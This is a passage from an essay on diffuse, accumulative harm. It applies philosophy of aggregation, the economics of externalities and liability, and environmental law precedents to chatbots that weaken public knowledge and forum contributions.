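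Kernohan later extended accumulative harm from air pollution to culture in his 1998 book *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression*. He argues that an oppressive culture spreads false assumptions about who is entitled to what, and that this "cultural pollution" harms people's interests in self-respect and in knowing what is good. Like smog, it is diffuse and people fail to notice it. For example, one advertisement that shows only men as doctors changes nobody's mind, but thousands of them over a childhood may convince a girl that medicine is not for her. She then suffers a large loss, as Parfit's victims do.

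A weak point in the comparison with smog is that exhaust damages people's lungs whatever they think about cars, while an advertisement affects people only through their own judgment, and they can ignore it or answer back. A liberal could therefore say that the remedy for a bad culture is to give other voices a fair hearing. Kernohan thinks this is not enough and wants the state to take a strong role in reforming the culture. Someone could accept his account of the harm and still think that government is the wrong body to remedy it.

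Public knowledge lies somewhere between the two. People can check a published voting deadline about as objectively as they can measure smog, but whether a country's political debate has become too uniform is much closer to Kernohan's subject.

### Headaches, a football match and a human life

The torturers' victims and the girl who gives up medicine each suffer a large loss. When every loss is small and falls on a different person, some philosophers deny that the losses can be added together. John Taurek is the most radical of them. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) recounts his example of a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek denies that the numbers give any reason to do so, and would toss a coin to give each person an equal chance.

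Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, argued that a loss is always a loss to someone, and that when five people die, nobody suffers five deaths. "Suffering is not additive in this way", he wrote, because many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He thought that calling five deaths worse than one treats people like objects whose value can be totalled. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, replied that numbers are always relevant and can sometimes be decisive.

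Few people fully accept Taurek's view, and legislators don't. A threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is hard to defend if 51 deaths are no worse than one. But many people share a more moderate version of his doubt, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon illustrated in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). A man called Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. No viewer loses anything close to what Jones is suffering, and the viewers' small losses don't combine into a claim that could compete with his.

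Philosophers usually state the general intuition as the claim that no number of headaches is worse than one death. Norcross (1997) challenges this intuition in *Comparing harms* on behalf of consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. One of his comparisons is with speed limits. A lower limit on motorways would save lives, but most people accept a higher one, so they seem to accept some deaths in return for a small convenience to many drivers.

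A year later he made the argument more exact. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, starts with two judgments that he thinks most people share:

- It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- It is better that five million people each run that risk than that five million people each have a moderate headache for a day.

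Five million such risks would kill about five people on average, and the chance that nobody dies is under 1 percent, so the first judgment is reasonable. The second fits how people behave. Someone with a bad headache will drive to a pharmacy even though the drive carries a tiny risk of death. If both judgments are true, one death is better than five million headaches, and the intuition is false.

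The argument depends on a step from choices about one's own life to choices about someone else's. The driver with a headache risks her own life to relieve her own pain, but if someone lets Jones die to spare other people their headaches, Jones gets nothing in return. A defender of the intuition can say that five million people may each accept a small risk for their own benefit, but that nobody may impose a certain death on one of them to benefit the rest. This reply seems right about the difference between the two situations. However, if all five million take the risk, about five of them will die, and the defender has to prefer this to a single death.

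### Adding only claims of comparable weight

*On the Moral Importance of Numbers* credits Frances Kamm with outlining a position between Taurek's and Norcross's, and Alex Voorhoeve with working it out in full. On this view, numbers count only among claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) begins with two common beliefs. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death. Many would also save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Adding up all claims contradicts the second belief, and refusing to add them at all contradicts the first.

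In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), Voorhoeve proposes counting a person's claim if one could sympathise with her wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. For example, someone who faces a life in bed can understandably want help before a stranger who is about to die, but someone with a headache can't. Voorhoeve also reports a survey in which a substantial majority of people had intuitions of this kind.

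The position can lead to circular judgments. Suppose that a thousand bedridden people outweigh one death, and that a million broken legs outweigh a thousand bedridden people. If a broken leg is too minor to count against a death, then one death outweighs the million broken legs. Each judgment is plausible, but no single ranking fits all three. Arguments like Norcross's, which move from death to headaches through a series of slightly lesser harms, rely on such a ranking. So does any regulator who converts every harm into dollars and compares the total with $1 billion.

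This view's most useful feature for a harm threshold is that a claim can be too small only relative to another claim. A viewer's interrupted match counts for nothing against Jones's agony, but it would count if the only competing claim were a technician's wish to finish work early.

### How much does one copier contribute?

If the losses add up, somebody still has to be responsible for them. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with a factory owner who releases poison into a stream and kills a girl in the village below. Consequentialists can easily condemn him, because she would have lived if he had not released the poison. They have more difficulty condemning any one of thousands of contributors to a harm, because the result would apparently have been the same without that contribution.

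Kagan answers that some acts do make the difference, even if nobody knows which. Suppose a farm raises chickens in batches of 100 and adds a batch for every 100 sold. Each purchase then has a 1 percent chance of triggering a whole batch, so on average it adds one chicken. Parfit had reasoned the same way about elections. He put the chance that one vote decides a US presidential election at one in a hundred million, when the country had two hundred million people. If voting takes $20 worth of someone's time, the expected benefit to the country exceeds that cost as long as the better candidate would bring the average American more than $10.

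The philosopher Mark Budolfson disputes the probability used in arguments like the one about chickens. Shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers hold stock, which absorbs most small changes in demand. A customer who knows this can be fairly sure that they are nowhere near the point where the farm changes its order, so the expected effect of one purchase is far smaller than one chicken.

Julia Nefsky, who named the "Problem of Collective Harm", has a different objection. Kagan argued that even the torturers' case must contain a trigger. If someone asked a victim after every turn how bad the pain was, the answer would have to change at some point, and that turn would have made the difference. Nefsky replied that the boundary between "mild" and "moderate" pain is vague, so a changed answer need not mean that the pain got worse at that moment. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms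 (2013)* defends the consequentialist side on the grounds that an act's expected harm is much the same whether many acts each make a very small difference or a few trigger a large one. This is persuasive if the whole harm must be made up of the effects of single acts, which Nefsky doubts.

*Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences (2020)* explains that Nefsky separates acts with a very small chance of mattering, like a vote, from acts that could make only a very small difference, like a turn of the torturers' switch. She proposes that people can help without making a difference, and that someone has a reason to contribute if the good result might fail to happen partly because too few people contributed.

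The town of 101 voters makes it possible to put numbers on this dispute. When 20 of them copy the AI, the majority's accuracy falls from 97.9 to 86.7 percent, a loss of 11.2 points, or 0.56 points per copier. But if one of the 20 went back to voting on his own judgment, the town would recover more than that. His vote matters almost only when the AI is wrong (20 percent of the time), exactly 50 of the other 81 voters are right (8.64 percent) and his own judgment would have been right (60 percent). The chance of all three is

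0.2 × 0.0864 × 0.6 = 1.04 percent

The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copiers, and subtracts the rare cases in which copying helps.

| Copiers | Town's loss of accuracy | Loss divided equally | Gain if one copier stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 points | 0.18 points | 0.58 points |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 0.56 points | 1.04 points |
| 40 | 17.9 points | 0.45 points | 0.002 points |

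The last two columns differ in every row. With 20 copiers, the separate effects add up to almost 21 points, nearly twice the town's loss. With 40, they add up to less than a tenth of a point, although the loss is 17.9 points. If a wrong vote on the river defences leads to a $10 million flood, each of 20 copiers costs the town about $104,000 in expected damage, but each of 40 costs it about $170.

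Parfit anticipated this in a 1988 draft. He wrote that equal shares are acceptable only when the average effect of an act equals its marginal effect, the difference that one more act makes. Otherwise, only the marginal effect matters. On that view, each of the 40 copiers does almost nothing wrong, much like a customer of Budolfson's well-stocked shop. Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, ask whether people who add to a harm that would happen anyway do wrong at all. Parfit thinks such people often should stop if there is even a slight chance that enough others will stop too, since stopping can't make things worse and might help. In the town, about 20 others would have to stop before one person's choice mattered much.

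These difficulties affect the copiers far more than the company whose AI they copy. If only one company supplies it, that company's product causes the entire 17.9 points, and a law can apply to the company without anyone having to work out what each user contributed. The difficulty returns if several companies sell AIs that make the same mistakes. When one withdraws its product, the voters switch to another and the town is no better off, so every company can say that its own product made no difference. Feinberg's method of assigning shares suits this situation better than trying to find the company that caused the loss.

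### Three reasons to object to the loss of public knowledge

Suppose the chatbot has caused public knowledge to decline. Someone could object because many people each lose a little, because a few people will later be badly hurt, or because a group has lost something that only a group can have. Each objection involves a different part of the philosophical debate and would need a differently worded harm threshold.

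If ten million people each spent two extra minutes a month looking for answers that a forum would once have provided, together they would lose four million hours a year, but each would lose only 24 minutes. Parfit would count the total, as he did with commuters who each save a little time by driving but delay a thousand others by two seconds. Taurek would not add up the losses, because no one person suffers the total.

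On Kamm and Voorhoeve's view, whether small losses can be added up depends on what would be given up to prevent them. If the remedy is for a company to pay for public archives, the claims on both sides may be small enough to compare. If the remedy is to add noise to the chatbot's answers, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, some patients may get a wrong diagnosis, and no number of lost minutes would justify that. The objection to adding up therefore limits what a government may do once a threshold is met more than it limits the threshold itself. Consistency also requires counting small gains. If the chatbot saves each of those people an hour a month, the total effect on their time is positive.

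A threshold based on this objection would be set as a total loss across everyone affected, after subtracting users' gains, with no minimum loss per person. It would also rule out remedies that put anyone at risk of serious harm.

**Small harms can lead to severe harm for some people later.** If the town votes wrongly on its river defences, people may drown. If a medical reference work falls out of date, some patients will get the wrong treatment. Arguments about headaches don't answer this objection, because a drowned resident has as strong a claim as anyone. The objection also covers Acemoglu and colleagues' scenario of collapse, in which everyone who comes later loses a great deal, as the torturers' victims do.

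A harder issue is how much weight to give a risk before anyone knows whom it will hurt. A one-in-a-million chance of drowning gives each resident only a tiny claim, which on Voorhoeve's test might not count against a serious harm to someone else. But if millions of people run the risk, someone will almost certainly drown, and that person's claim is as strong as any. Philosophers who reject unlimited adding disagree about whether to weigh the tiny claims or the strong one. They also disagree with Norcross about whether the chatbot's benefits can cancel such deaths. If better medical answers save 100 people and 20 others die because a reference work was neglected, the net gain is 80 lives, but someone who considers each person's claim may think the company still owes something to the 20.

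Legislators could address this objection by counting expected deaths and serious injuries over a period of years. They could keep SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" but would have to remove the requirement of a single incident and the short list of dangerous conduct.

Some goods can only be held by a group. The two neighbours arguing about a vaccine shared a trust in the hospital statistics that neither could have had alone, just as nobody can have a living language alone. Smuha's societal harm is the loss of such a good. Taurek's argument against adding up separate people's losses doesn't apply, because the group as a whole bears this loss.

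His other idea, that a loss must be a loss to someone, does. Scanlon's theory has a similar requirement, because it depends on what individuals could reasonably object to. Defenders of shared knowledge can answer that each neighbour loses the ability to settle arguments with the other. But if that is the whole loss, it is again a sum of individual losses, some of which may be trivial. The objection is independent of the other two only if shared knowledge has value beyond what it does for each member of the group. Kernohan avoids having to claim this by tying cultural harm to every individual's interest in knowing what is good.

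A threshold of this kind would describe a condition to preserve, such as a minimum number of independently maintained reference works in a field, or contributions that stay above some fraction of their earlier level. It would not require a victim or an injury, so it could apply to the chatbot early. It would also give officials the most discretion, because they would have to decide what a healthy state of public knowledge looks like before anyone had been harmed.

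## Externalities and the choice between lawsuits, taxes and rules

Economists usually assume, with Parfit and against Taurek, that losses to different people can be added together. They put everyone's gains and losses into money and add them up, so a loss spread over a million people counts as much as the same total loss to one person. But preventing a harm also requires somebody to have a reason to act, and people have no reason to act on a loss they don't notice.

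### A question that nobody else can read

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the British economist Arthur Pigou distinguished an activity's private cost, which the person doing it pays, from its social cost, which also includes the cost to everyone else. A factory owner pays for coal and wages but not for the washing that soot ruins in the next street. The ruined washing is an externality, a cost or benefit that is not reflected in an activity's price and falls on people who had no say in it. Because the owner ignores this cost, the factory makes too much soot. Pigou proposed a tax equal to the external cost.

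When an activity's externality is a benefit, people do too little of it. A good answer on a public forum is close to what economists call a public good, since any number of people can read it without using it up and the writer can't easily charge them. Writers get almost none of the benefit, so they write fewer answers than readers would be willing to pay for.

Suppose a programmer runs into a problem with new software. She can post a question on a public forum and wait, or ask a chatbot and save time worth $2. If she asks the chatbot, a million people who later have the same problem find no public answer, and each loses a thousandth of a cent on average. Together they lose $10, so the net loss is $8.

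It may seem odd to call this a harm, because the programmer took nothing from the readers and only failed to give them something. Economists would count the missing $10 either way, and Pigou's reasoning supports paying her to post as much as taxing her for not posting. Courts do see a difference, and seldom make people pay for failing to help strangers. The chatbot company is less innocent than she is, because its product draws on earlier public answers while reducing the supply of new ones.

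The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the people affected could solve such problems by bargaining. The readers could offer the programmer $5 to post her question, which would leave her $3 better off and them $5 better off. If bargaining cost nothing, someone would make this deal whatever the law said, and the law would affect only who paid whom. Coase's point was that bargaining does cost something, and here it costs far too much. The readers don't yet know that they will have the same problem as the programmer. Each would owe half a thousandth of a cent, less than the cost of making any payment, and each could leave the others to pay.

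Personal data shows the same pattern. Ben-Shahar (2018), in *Data Pollution*, observes that contracts protect data well when a leak would hurt the customer, as with browsing records from adult websites. But customers rarely bargain over harm their data might do to other people.

Bargains between large firms are easier. In 2024 both Google and OpenAI made deals with Stack Overflow to use its content, and chatbot companies have a reason to keep such sites running because they need new material. But a deal with the site doesn't change the programmer's choice, because she still saves $2 by asking in private.

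### Whether lawsuits would work

Victims who can't bargain can sometimes sue, and the threat of a lawsuit makes others careful. The threat disappears when a loss is too small to be worth suing over, which is Smuha's threshold problem. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows how this can leave society worse off. If a precaution costing a hundredth of the harm would certainly prevent it, but the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, victims won't sue, so injurers won't take the precaution.

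Courts can sometimes make up for rare lawsuits by raising damages. If an injurer is sued only one time in ten, making it pay ten times the harm restores the right incentive. This doesn't help the forum readers, because a court would have to multiply a reader's loss by 40 million for her to recover a $400 court fee.

Governments therefore often use safety rules instead. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

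The chatbot's developer knows more than officials about part of the problem, because it sees what people ask and could check which questions have no public answer. It knows no more than officials about what happens to forums afterwards. Another advantage of lawsuits is that victims report harm that officials would miss, but the forum readers don't know that they have lost anything.

A company's ability to pay matters less in ordinary cases. A large AI company could pay for a steady loss of, say, $100 million a year, but not for the kind of collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled, and it might no longer exist by the time the damage appeared. Shavell's reasoning supports acting in advance for that worst case.

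The chance of a lawsuit is the factor that weighs most heavily. In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + P(x) × q × min(h, y)

A company spends x on preventing harm. P(x) is the probability of harm, which falls as x rises, h is the size of the harm, y is the most the company can pay, and q is the probability that someone sues. Society would want the company to minimise x + P(x) × h, but the company takes only as much care as would be right for a harm of q × min(h, y). If the harm is $100 million, the company can pay all of it, and the chance of a suit is 1 percent, the company acts as if the harm were $1 million. Shavell mentions environmental harm that is "highly dispersed" as a case where injurers may escape suit. The chance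 that the forum readers would sue is practically zero.

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation, because courts are needed only after something goes wrong, while regulators have to be paid all the time. That advantage shrinks when the harm is continuous. Shavell's overview also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Dividing $10 among a million readers, at a thousandth of a cent each, would cost far more than $10.

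In the model, rules alone work best when lawsuits are very unlikely, and rules combined with lawsuits work best when lawsuits deter to some extent. The chatbot causes both kinds of harm. Liability can play a part when a wrong answer makes someone miss a voting deadline, but if the thinning of the public record needs a remedy, it needs a rule. However, a regulator who knows only the average risk has to set one standard for everyone, and Shavell shows that it will be too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

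Lawsuits might not help even if they were easy to bring. Most accident law uses negligence, under which an injurer pays only for taking too little care. Shavell points out that this leaves people free to do too much of a risky activity, as long as they do it carefully. The loss to the public record depends on how many people stop posting, and a well-built chatbot probably draws away more of them than a bad one.

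### What courts accept as an injury

In the United States, the right to bring a case to court is called standing. According to the Paul, Weiss law firm memo *Supreme Court Limits Standing for Statutory Claims*, a person suing in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a judgment can remedy.

The Supreme Court tightened the first requirement in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). According to Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, the credit agency TransUnion had wrongly labelled 8,185 people as potential terrorists and drug traffickers and sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to outsiders. The Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm from the false labels. The other 6,332 had false labels in files that no lender had seen. Foley & Lardner's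 *Supreme Court Rules Injury at Law Insufficiently Concrete* quotes the Court's rule that an "informational injury that causes no adverse effects" is not enough.

Congress can't easily get around this. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the ruling limits both Congress's power to decide what counts as an injury and damages claims over a mere risk of harm. Even if Congress gave every citizen a right to a well-maintained public record, a citizen would still have to show how the record's decline had harmed her.

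A plaintiff would have trouble showing that a particular reader lost something and that the chatbot caused it, as plaintiffs in climate change lawsuits have found. The loss need not be large, because the Court has said that losing even a small amount of money ordinarily counts as an injury. State courts can set looser rules, and government agencies can enforce a statute without having suffered an injury themselves.

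The EU has approached the matter from the other side, by listing the kinds of damage that count. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers AI systems and doesn't require the victim to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* records, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Compensation is available for "only the following types of damage":

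- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to mental health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work.

The directive it replaces excluded property damage below 500 ECU, the forerunner of the euro. The new one has no such minimum, but it still limits which kinds of harm count, and that limit is what matters for shared knowledge. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves, and the directive doesn't list a less reliable public record as a harm.

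The directive does loosen the causation test. If a case is too technically complex for a victim to prove, a court can presume that the defect caused the damage once the victim shows that this is likely. That could help a patient who followed wrong medical advice from a chatbot, although the directive also states that information is not a product, and courts will have to decide how far that protects chatbot answers. The presumption doesn't help the forum readers, since a chatbot that answers well isn't defective.

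National laws can still provide compensation for other kinds of damage, but they may not go much further. In *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, Li considers a social media platform that uses AI to manipulate its users, and thinks their loss of autonomy alone is unlikely to count as damage.

### Pooling small claims

Class actions let one group of lawyers sue for everyone with the same complaint. Suppose each question that the chatbot keeps off public forums costs later readers $10 in total. A class action over one missing answer would be worth only $10, but if the chatbot keeps ten million new questions a year off the forums, the loss is $100 million a year, which would interest many lawyers. If 100 million people share that loss, each is owed $1.

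Collecting and paying out that money is harder. After *TransUnion*, every member of a class who wants damages in federal court needs a concrete injury, so the lawyers would have to identify people who had looked for missing answers. When individual payments would be tiny, courts have sometimes given the money to organisations that serve the class's interests, an arrangement called cy pres. In a case about Google sharing users' search terms with websites, about $5.3 million remained after fees for an estimated 129 million people, or roughly 4 cents each, and the settlement sent it to research and privacy groups instead. The same arrangement could pay for public archives. But in 2019 the Supreme Court returned the Google case to a lower court to decide whether the users had standing, leaving the legality of such payments unsettled.

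Claims based on the risk of future harm face a similar problem. Ben-Shahar describes how a court could compensate everyone in a data breach for a higher chance of identity theft, which costs a victim $1,500 on average. If the breach raised each person's chance by one percentage point, each would get $15. Courts have mostly refused such claims. A claim over the risk that a neglected medical reference work will one day harm patients would be even weaker, because nobody knows how much that risk has risen.

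Public nuisance comes closest to what Smuha calls societal harm. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the general public shares, such as using a river, so a claim doesn't require adding up individual losses. Private citizens can usually sue only if their damage differs in kind from everyone else's, which leaves most cases to governments. Ben-Shahar reports that governments rarely bring such cases and that nuisance law failed to control industrial pollution.

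A government that did sue over the chatbot would have to persuade a court that the public has a right to a well-maintained record and that selling a lawful product that works is a nuisance. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim of this kind in 2021, when it overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson for marketing opioids, although opioids had killed many identifiable people. That decision binds only Oklahoma's courts.

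### A tax on questions

Ben-Shahar concludes that private lawsuits can't control the social harm from personal data, and proposes borrowing from environmental law. One of his examples of this harm is Strava, a fitness app that published a map of where its users exercised. Clusters of joggers in remote places revealed secret US military sites. The map was dangerous even if it violated no user's privacy, and no single jogger's data would have revealed the sites. He considers limits on collecting data, liability for leaks, and a tax on data.

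A tax suits diffuse harm because it needs no victim, incident or lawsuit. It applies to every unit of an activity, however little harm each unit does, so it needs no harm threshold. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proves that a tax is better than liability when the chance of a suit is below a certain level. In his model, officials can't observe which activities are more harmful, so the best tax equals the average harm per unit, which is too low for the most harmful activities and too high for the least harmful. He suspects that taxes work best for air pollution, where one ton of a pollutant does about as much harm as another. Governments have used them mainly for pollution, as he notes in *The Corrective Tax versus Liability*.

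Questions to a chatbot vary much more in the harm they cause than tons of a pollutant do. Suppose twenty people each gain $2 by asking a chatbot one question. Nineteen of the questions already have a good public answer, so asking them privately harms nobody. The other is new, and asking it privately costs later readers $10. The average harm is 50 cents per question. The table shows the total gain under different policies, treating tax payments as money that moves from users to the state.

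| Policy | What happens | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | All twenty ask the chatbot | $30.00 |
| 50-cent tax on every question | All twenty still ask | $30.00 |
| $2.50 tax on every question | Nobody asks | $0 |
| $10 tax on new questions only | Nineteen ask, one posts publicly | $38.00 |
| A fund pays someone $3 to publish the missing answer | All twenty ask | $37.00 |
| The company publishes the answer for 10 cents | All twenty ask | $39.90 |

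The 50-cent tax, which equals the average harm, changes nobody's behaviour because each user gains more than that from asking. In reality some users would gain less and stop asking, but most of their questions would be harmless. A higher tax is worse than doing nothing. The tax on new questions works well, but someone has to identify which questions are new. The 50-cent tax does raise $10, more than three times what the fund needs to get the missing answer written. The best use of a tax here may be to pay for public knowledge, not to discourage chatbot use.

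The 50-cent figure is invented, and it may be impossible to find the real one. Estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide are disputed, but they are based on measurements. Ben-Shahar concedes that nobody knows how much harm a distorted presidential election does, and that practical problems might make a data tax unworkable. He still favours a small one, because even a token charge would make firms consider whether they need the data.

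A subsidy could even be more appropriate than a small tax, because AI answers also benefit people who didn't ask for them. A nurse who checks a dose with a chatbot may spare a patient an injury. If one answer in ten gives somebody else a benefit worth $6, the average outside benefit is 60 cents per question, which is more than the 50 cents of harm. Pigou's reasoning would then support a subsidy of 10 cents. Writing about data, Ben-Shahar replies that companies can charge for the benefits they create and so don't need a public reward for them, while nobody charges them for the harm. This reply is convincing for the programmer's $2 but less so for the patient, who never deals with the chatbot company, and Ben-Shahar accepts that some benefits are too diffuse for companies to charge for.

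Some economists would tax advertising instead. In 2019 Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising, partly to push platforms toward subscriptions, and Maryland adopted a tax on digital advertising in 2021. Such a tax has an obvious base, and no one has to put a value on a forum post. But it addresses a different problem, the profit platforms make from holding people's attention. A chatbot company funded by subscriptions would pay nothing, while forums and local newspapers that depend on advertising would pay unless the law exempted smaller firms, as Maryland's does.

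### Duties set in advance

As in the last row of the table, a law could require developers to publish their AI's answers to new questions, with the user's consent and without personal details. Users would keep their $2, and later readers would get most of their $10 if the answers were right and people could find them. The duty would apply regardless of whether there was a victim or how much harm was done. Unlike the cap on AI precision that Acemoglu and colleagues studied, which is also a rule set in advance, it wouldn't make the product worse.

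Rules can also strengthen lawsuits. *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* argues that regulators' standards for the data in AI systems can help judges decide what care a company should have taken. If the law required developers to check their voting information before an election, a voter who missed a deadline because of wrong information would have a simpler case against a company that hadn't checked.

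Ben-Shahar is wary of broad restrictions. EU data law allows companies to collect data only for specified purposes, which can rule out benefits nobody foresaw, such as using internet search records to help detect epidemics. Permits avoid blanket bans, but reviewing each application is slow. He also expects officials to refuse too many, because people more readily notice the harms officials allow than the benefits they prevent. Both problems would affect a regulator who had to approve chatbots according to their expected effect on public knowledge.

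One of his suggestions is to restrict only the largest databases, which would spare small companies the cost of compliance. This could suit chatbots too, since a service with a few thousand users can hardly draw most people away from a forum. The threshold would then be based on size instead of harm, and a regulator could check it without first proving that any harm had occurred.

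## Environmental law: regulating pollution without a named victim

Air pollution law has bound companies for decades without requiring anyone to prove who got hurt. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits how much of six common pollutants the outdoor air may contain. The limit for lead is 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over three months. The EPA chose that figure in 2008 mainly to protect young children's intelligence. It aimed to keep the average loss in the most exposed children below about two IQ points, a loss too small for a parent or doctor to detect in any one child.

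Each state must measure its air and, where pollution exceeds a limit, draw up a plan that divides the necessary cuts among factories, power stations and other sources. A factory then breaks the law by exceeding its permit, whether or not its smoke harmed anyone. This is close to Feinberg's proposal that legislators fix a tolerable total and share it out. Officials consider severity once, when they choose the limit, and nobody has to identify a victim, a single event or a single culprit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not weigh costs when it sets these limits, but states can consider them when they divide up the cuts.

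The Clean Air Act also contains a "cause or contribute" test for new cars and lorries. The EPA must set emission standards for any pollutant from these vehicles that it judges helps to cause air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The test covers a source that adds to a danger even if that source could not create the danger alone.

Both kinds of rule allow officials to act before they are certain, which environmental lawyers call precaution. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This wording lowers the proof required but still sets a harm threshold, because the threatened damage must be severe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of precaution forbid everything, because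 regulation has risks too. A strong version would forbid both adding noise to a chatbot's medical answers and leaving the chatbot alone, because both carry risks.

### Lead in petrol, benzene at work

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages. Makers of lead additives, including the Ethyl Corporation, sued. People also take in lead from food, water and old paint, and the companies argued that the EPA had to show that lead from exhaust would do harm by itself.

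The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected that argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that measuring the effect of exhaust lead alone made as little sense as measuring that of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose. The EPA could instead ask whether exhaust added significantly to the lead already in people's bodies. The court also held that endangering people means threatening them with harm, even if no injury ever occurs. A small risk of grave harm could count, as could a larger risk of milder harm.

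The dissenting judges thought the evidence was too weak. A national survey later supported the EPA, finding that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, in step with the fall in leaded petrol. Congress added the words "may reasonably be anticipated to" in 1977, and the Supreme Court has since described that change as endorsing the *Ethyl* decision.

Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court demanded more evidence from a different agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA's policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. It hadn't estimated how many cases the lower limit would prevent. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality of the Court,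 held that OSHA first had to show that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. Without that requirement, he argued, Congress would have given the agency almost unlimited power over industry.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. Both figures describe the risk to one person. The United States had about 226 million people in 1980. If each drank two glasses of chlorinated water a day, a one-in-a-billion risk per glass would cause about 165 deaths a year. Parfit's warning about nuclear engineers who ignore one-in-a-million risks applies here too.

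The ruling didn't require certainty and let OSHA err on the side of protecting workers when interpreting data. In 1987 OSHA reissued the limit of 1 part per million with the risk calculation the Court had asked for. It estimated that a working lifetime of exposure to 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at 1 part per million. The requirement to show a significant risk therefore delayed the rule by seven years without changing the limit. The same requirement would probably block any rule against a harm like the decline of public knowledge, for which nobody has a comparable calculation.

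### Fifty deaths that nobody could find

Radiation protection offers the clearest example of adding up tiny risks. Radiation doses are measured in sieverts, and regulators commonly assume a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert. They also assume that the risk is proportional to the dose all the way down to zero. Suppose a million people each receive one millisievert, a thousandth of a sievert:

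1,000,000 people × 0.001 sieverts × 0.05 = 50 expected deaths

Each person's added risk is one in 20,000. In a rich country, where roughly one person in five dies of cancer, about 200,000 of the million would die of it anyway. No doctor could tell the extra 50 from the rest. To detect the effect statistically, researchers would need about a billion people in each group, according to the formula used earlier to size a trial for detecting a small shift in votes.

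The same calculation would also give 50 deaths if 100 million people each received a far smaller dose of 0.01 millisieverts, about what they get from natural sources in a day and a half. Natural radiation averages about 2.4 millisieverts per person a year, so this method attributes roughly a million deaths a year worldwide to it.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, said in its 2007 recommendations that calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial individual doses "should be avoided". One millisievert a year is the commission's own limit for public exposure from planned sources, so it isn't clearly trivial, but regulators usually treat a hundredth of that as trivial. The commission's reason is that such calculations are uncertain. Nobody has observed the effects of doses this small, so the number of deaths depends entirely on the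 assumption that risk falls in proportion to dose.

Even so, the commission kept that assumption as a prudent basis for setting limits. It also still uses total doses to compare ways of protecting people, for instance when an operator chooses between two plant designs. A total can therefore help officials decide where to spend money on protection even if it can't establish that anyone died. But the assumption is disputed, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on it.

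Estimates of a chatbot's effect on an election call for similar caution. Scaling down the measured influence of a nine-minute argument to estimate the influence of a passing remark would mean guessing that influence is proportional to exposure.

### Greenhouse gases and the cause or contribute test

Climate change strained the Clean Air Act's test the most, because it harms the whole world and has billions of contributors. In 2003 the EPA refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, arguing that the Act didn't authorise rules about global climate change. Massachusetts and others took the case to the Supreme Court and won five to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

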